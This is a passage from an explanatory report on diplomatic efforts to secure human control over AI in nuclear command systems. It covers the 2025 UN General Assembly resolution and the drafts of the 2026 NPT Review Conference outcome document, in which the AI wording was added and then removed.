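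Events in New York also complicate Alvira's forecast. She cites China's objection as an example of resistance, but China objected to an undefined phrase, and Xi had already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dispute over reporting showed strong resistance to opening up the supporting systems. A promise limited to the launch decision may have been achievable without starting from safeguards.

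The NPT is also limited as a forum for AI because India, Israel and Pakistan are not parties to it and, in practice, any party can block a text. All three are members of the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over any member's objections.

### The General Assembly resolution

In October 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a draft UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Of the six, only Kazakhstan belongs to the Stockholm Initiative. Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland and others later joined as sponsors.

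The first demand, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is for "human control and oversight" over these systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Agyeman had asked for human control over a decision. The sponsors went well beyond that by asking for control over the systems that lead to the decision and carry it out, which comes closer to human involvement in every critical step. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, adds that the resolution encourages states to study the dangers together and calls on nuclear-armed states to act immediately to ensure that humans have ultimate control. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, even when they begin with "demands".

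The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The vote probably took place by 1 November, when NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported it. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that voting on all the drafts began on 30 October, though Klare dates this vote to 6 November. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record.

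Russia and the United States opposed the resolution. Klare does not report how China, France and the United Kingdom voted, or how Russia explained its vote. He quotes a US explanation, but it concerned a different resolution, on military AI in general, which the United States said could lead to "a global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, before the change of administration. Klare sees the same outlook behind its vote on the nuclear resolution. That is plausible, but the objection is to international regulation of AI and has little to do with who should decide on a nuclear launch.

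American policy had already covered much of what the resolution demanded. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. Because a government can follow such a policy and still oppose a General Assembly resolution demanding it, the vote is a poor guide to what the nuclear-weapon States do in practice. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), published shortly before the vote, found that human control had become more prominent in multilateral talks while national positions remained unclear.

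The vote was a better guide to the prospects for agreed text at the 2026 Review Conference, and it was discouraging. The resolution's supporters could outvote Russia and the United States in the General Assembly, but at the Review Conference either country could block consensus. Wording that extended to command systems therefore had little chance. A sentence limited to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons had a better chance, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised more than that in 2022, and China had accepted such control in 2024. Russia's position was the main unknown, and the United States had become harder to predict. Even if adopted, the sentence would have had limited value, since at least four of the five nuclear-weapon states would have been repeating what they had already said. The United Nations reports that the first draft of the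 2026 outcome document referred to human control over nuclear weapons but the fourth revision did not.

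## The 2026 Review Conference: how the AI wording was added and removed

The Eleventh Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 under Do Hung Viet, Viet Nam's ambassador to the United Nations. Over the next four weeks he circulated five drafts of an outcome document. The first three had a paragraph on human control, which mentioned AI in the second and third drafts. Viet cut the paragraph from the fourth draft, and two days later the conference ended without an agreed outcome.

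### Positions before the first draft

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had promised human control in 2022. The United States was the hardest of the three to predict because it had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject in 2025. It removed much of the doubt on 1 May by joining a statement with the other two, which the United Kingdom read out in Main Committee I, the committee on disarmament. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), the three reaffirmed their promise of human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They also said that the ultimate decision should "never be delegated to artificial intelligence", a phrase with no equivalent in their 2022 paper.

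The new sentence names AI but promises less than the old one, because it covers only the final order.

Costa Rica's delegate, who spoke next, warned that AI in nuclear command shortens the time for decisions and weakens human oversight, and went further by asking the conference to agree on concrete measures to reduce the risk. Costa Rica also argued that humanitarian law already requires humans to decide on nuclear use. That reading is contested, as a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has shown. New Zealand spoke more generally of "novel strategic technologies" that make a crisis harder to manage.

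### The five drafts

Viet issued his first draft, known as the zero draft, on 6 May. In 2022, delegates had seen no comparable draft until the final week (Elbahtimy, *The Clock Ticks Down*, 2026). The earlier start gave governments more time to request both additions and deletions.

The fullest record of the wording is a pair of unsigned comparisons posted online as *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. The host site labels them unverified, but their key phrases match shorter quotations in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* and Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026).

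| Date | Symbol | Wording | Who is addressed | Strength of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | CRP.2 (zero draft), para. 61 | "human control over nuclear weapons at all times"; measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control | Nobody by name on human control; all parties on the measures | "Calls for" human control; "calls on" parties to work towards agreed measures |
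| 13 May | CRP.2/Rev.1, para. 60 | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons"; AI named as a particular risk | As before | As before, and "welcomes" the nuclear-weapon States' own statements |
| 17 May | CRP.2/Rev.2, para. 59 | "full and effective" human control over the same decisions; AI still named; command and control no longer mentioned | Nobody by name on human control; all parties on discussions | "Calls for" human control, and for discussions aimed at agreeing measures |
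| Night of 20–21 May | CRP.2/Rev.3 | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies"; nothing on human control or AI | The nuclear-weapon States | Calls on them to "explore voluntary measures" |
| 22 May | CRP.2/Rev.4 | The same generic reference | The nuclear-weapon States | Voluntary measures |

Viet's zero draft went further than the recommendations from the 2025 preparatory session. Those covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, whereas the zero draft covered the weapons themselves, as the African Group had wanted in 2025. The zero draft did not mention AI. It used "effective" where the African Group had said "meaningful", which China had criticised as undefined, although "effective" is hardly better defined.

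Rev.1 was narrower on human control and more explicit about AI. The Arms Control Association reports that several states had pressed for stronger language on AI in nuclear command, and attributes the new words "in particular artificial intelligence" to them. It does not name the states, though Costa Rica had made such a request on 1 May and the Stockholm Initiative had made similar ones in its 2025 working paper. On human control, Viet borrowed vocabulary from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, who speak of "control and involvement" and of "employment". But he left out their words about informing and executing a decision, so they could have accepted Rev.1 without promising anything new.

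The companion *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* shows that in Rev.2 Viet added the word "full" to the call for human control but removed the reference to "interference in communications and command and control". This left the paragraph mentioning AI without specifying which part of a nuclear system it might endanger. He also added a phrase about maximising the benefits of new technology for disarmament and non-proliferation, a theme that several delegations had raised the year before.

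Accounts disagree about the symbol of the last draft. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that it appeared under a new code, CRP.4. The United Nations gives CRP.2/Rev.4, and the American delegate referred to "revision 4" in his closing remarks. Both accounts plainly describe the same text, since both say it dropped the paragraphs on nuclear sharing and North Korea and put brackets around a paragraph on Iran. CRP.2/Rev.4 is the better-supported symbol. The United Nations lists the generic reference to emerging technologies among the contents of Rev.4, so that reference survived into the last draft.

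### Who opposed the AI wording

Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". Rauf, a former IAEA official with decades of experience on NPT delegations, circulated his own comparison of the last two drafts to diplomats in Vienna. He may well have heard this from someone in the room. But he gives no date for the objection and quotes no Russian statement on AI, although he quotes Russia on other subjects.

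The public debates do not explain why the AI wording was removed. Main Committee I went through Rev.1 on 14 and 15 May, and the Arms Control Association's account of those two days records no objection to the AI paragraph, though it names the objectors to many others. Russia found the phrase "norm against nuclear testing" too abstract. France and Russia disliked the new emphasis on urgency, China objected to a call for multilateral arms control frameworks, and the United States and Russia opposed a call for no-first-use pledges.

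On Monday 18 May, Viet opened a plenary debate on Rev.2, starting with the preamble. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), a transcript of the afternoon session, shows Russia objecting to a passage that tied principles such as transparency to disarmament in particular. Elbahtimy reports that delegates had not finished the preamble after two full sessions, and that Viet moved the talks behind closed doors on Tuesday. The AI passage was operative paragraph 59, so the open debate never reached it. The paragraph was gone from the next text Viet presented in public, on 21 May. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he asked delegations to consider whether they could accept each paragraph, rather than continue looking for ways to improve it.

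Any Russian objection must therefore have come in committee, in writing or in private, and none of these accounts gives Russia's reasons in its own words. One possible reason is that Rev.1 and Rev.2 would have had the conference welcome the nuclear-weapon States' statements on human control, and Russia had not joined the best-known ones. Russia would have been welcoming a promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States at a conference where, it said in its closing remarks, many delegations had come to settle "political scores". Russia had also voted against the General Assembly's resolution.

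Russia probably opposed the AI wording, then, but it is less plausible that it was alone. Elbahtimy writes of "states", in the plural, that were reluctant to accept limits on military AI. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon States worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, though they do not mention AI among these. The paragraph also covered both human control and a call to agree measures on AI risks. The United States had publicly endorsed human control, but it had complained in 2025 about global governance of AI and may have been less happy with the call for measures.

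Viet cut both ideas, though he could have kept the second if Russia had objected only to the first. In the same draft he reduced the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, so he may simply have dropped whatever needed more negotiation than the remaining two days allowed.

China's position is less clear than in 2025, when it objected openly to the word "meaningful". No 2026 account mentions a Chinese complaint about human control. A renewal of the American and Chinese presidents' 2024 statement on human control might have helped. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May, the day after Viet issued Rev.1. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "denuclearization", but the Arms Control Association saw no progress on the nuclear questions before the conference.

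### How the risk-reduction measures became voluntary

Viet weakened the rest of the risk-reduction text in the same overnight revision. In the first three drafts, the conference asked the five nuclear-weapon States to agree on "measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", such as the lowest feasible levels of alert, agreements to notify one another and exchange data, and procedures that would give leaders more time to decide. Since 13 May the list had been qualified by the phrase "without prejudice to national security", so no government would have had to do anything it considered dangerous.

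Rev.3 asked the five only to "explore voluntary measures", and added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures". Elbahtimy notes that it dropped the items on alert levels and data exchange. He expected this to disappoint Switzerland and other states that had pushed for a standard framework throughout the conference. Rev.3 was also the first draft written as a set of decisions, so adopting it would have made this limited request a formal decision of the parties.

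The zero draft already listed crisis communications and contacts between armed forces, and it included a request that the five nuclear-weapon states agree on measures. The United Nations nevertheless describes the final draft's references to both as "more developed" than those in the zero draft. Its summary of the final draft does not mention the item on decision time.

Losing that item may matter more for AI than losing the sentence on human control, because a promise that a human will decide doesn't give a leader more time to discover that a warning is false.

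In return, Rev.3 offered non-nuclear-weapon States one plenary session on each nuclear-weapon State's national report at every Review Conference. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would collect questions in advance. Like the chair's proposals in Vienna in 2023, these sessions would have given governments a chance to ask about AI. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had supported a mechanism of this kind in their statement of 1 May.

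Viet weakened this too in the final draft. The sessions would now take place only in the next review cycle and would no longer have to include "interactive discussion". They would be held as a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy takes to mean one without civil society or international organisations. On the last evening the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. China replied that the parties could not pick out one part of a package, Russia also rejected the idea, and the proposal failed for lack of consensus.

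### Why the President withheld the text

A dispute over Iran ended the conference, reaching its crisis point after the AI wording had been removed. The zero draft had expressed concern about an IAEA finding that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, and grave concern about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Viet left the sentence on the attacks out of Rev.1. In Rev.3 he added a line stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In the final draft, the line was in paragraph 15, the only paragraph in brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not settled.

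Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its facilities. Elbahtimy explains that Viet could have put the draft forward anyway, which would have forced any government that opposed it to object in public. Viet chose not to. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus, so no state had blocked it, and that he wanted to remain neutral. Rauf adds that China reportedly suggested this course.

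The United States still blamed Iran and said it had been ready to accept Rev.4. Viet called the Iran language "a very important reason" for the failure but said other sections also posed difficulties. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the Arms Control Association's director, puts more of the blame for the weak text on the five nuclear-weapon States, which it says forced out any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. According to Elbahtimy, by the last day many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the parties adopted the draft.

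None of the closing statements that the United Nations summarises mentions human control. If the United States and Iran had compromised, the parties might have adopted Rev.4, and the agreed text would have contained one general phrase about emerging technologies. The dispute over Iran therefore deprived the parties of the sessions on national reports, but not of a commitment on human control, which Rev.4 did not include.

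### After the conference

Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (October 2026) concluded that the conference had failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. This is a fair assessment of the outcome, although the working draft explicitly addressed the link for about a week in May.

States that want a commitment on human control have another forum in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose parties scheduled their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026. Rauf counts 99 parties to that treaty and notes that none of the five nuclear-weapon States has attended its meetings, even as an observer. Without them, the parties can agree on wording more easily, but that wording does not commit any government that would have to apply it.

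The NPT parties did agree to hold the Twelfth Review Conference in New York in 2031, after preparatory sessions in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030. The Netherlands and thirty other states had proposed holding it in 2030 after only two preparatory sessions, which would have made up some of the time lost to the pandemic, but found too little support. The UN secretariat had identified 10 to 21 July 2028 as the available dates in Vienna, so governments that want to revive the paragraph on human control will probably have to wait until then to propose it at a formal NPT session.
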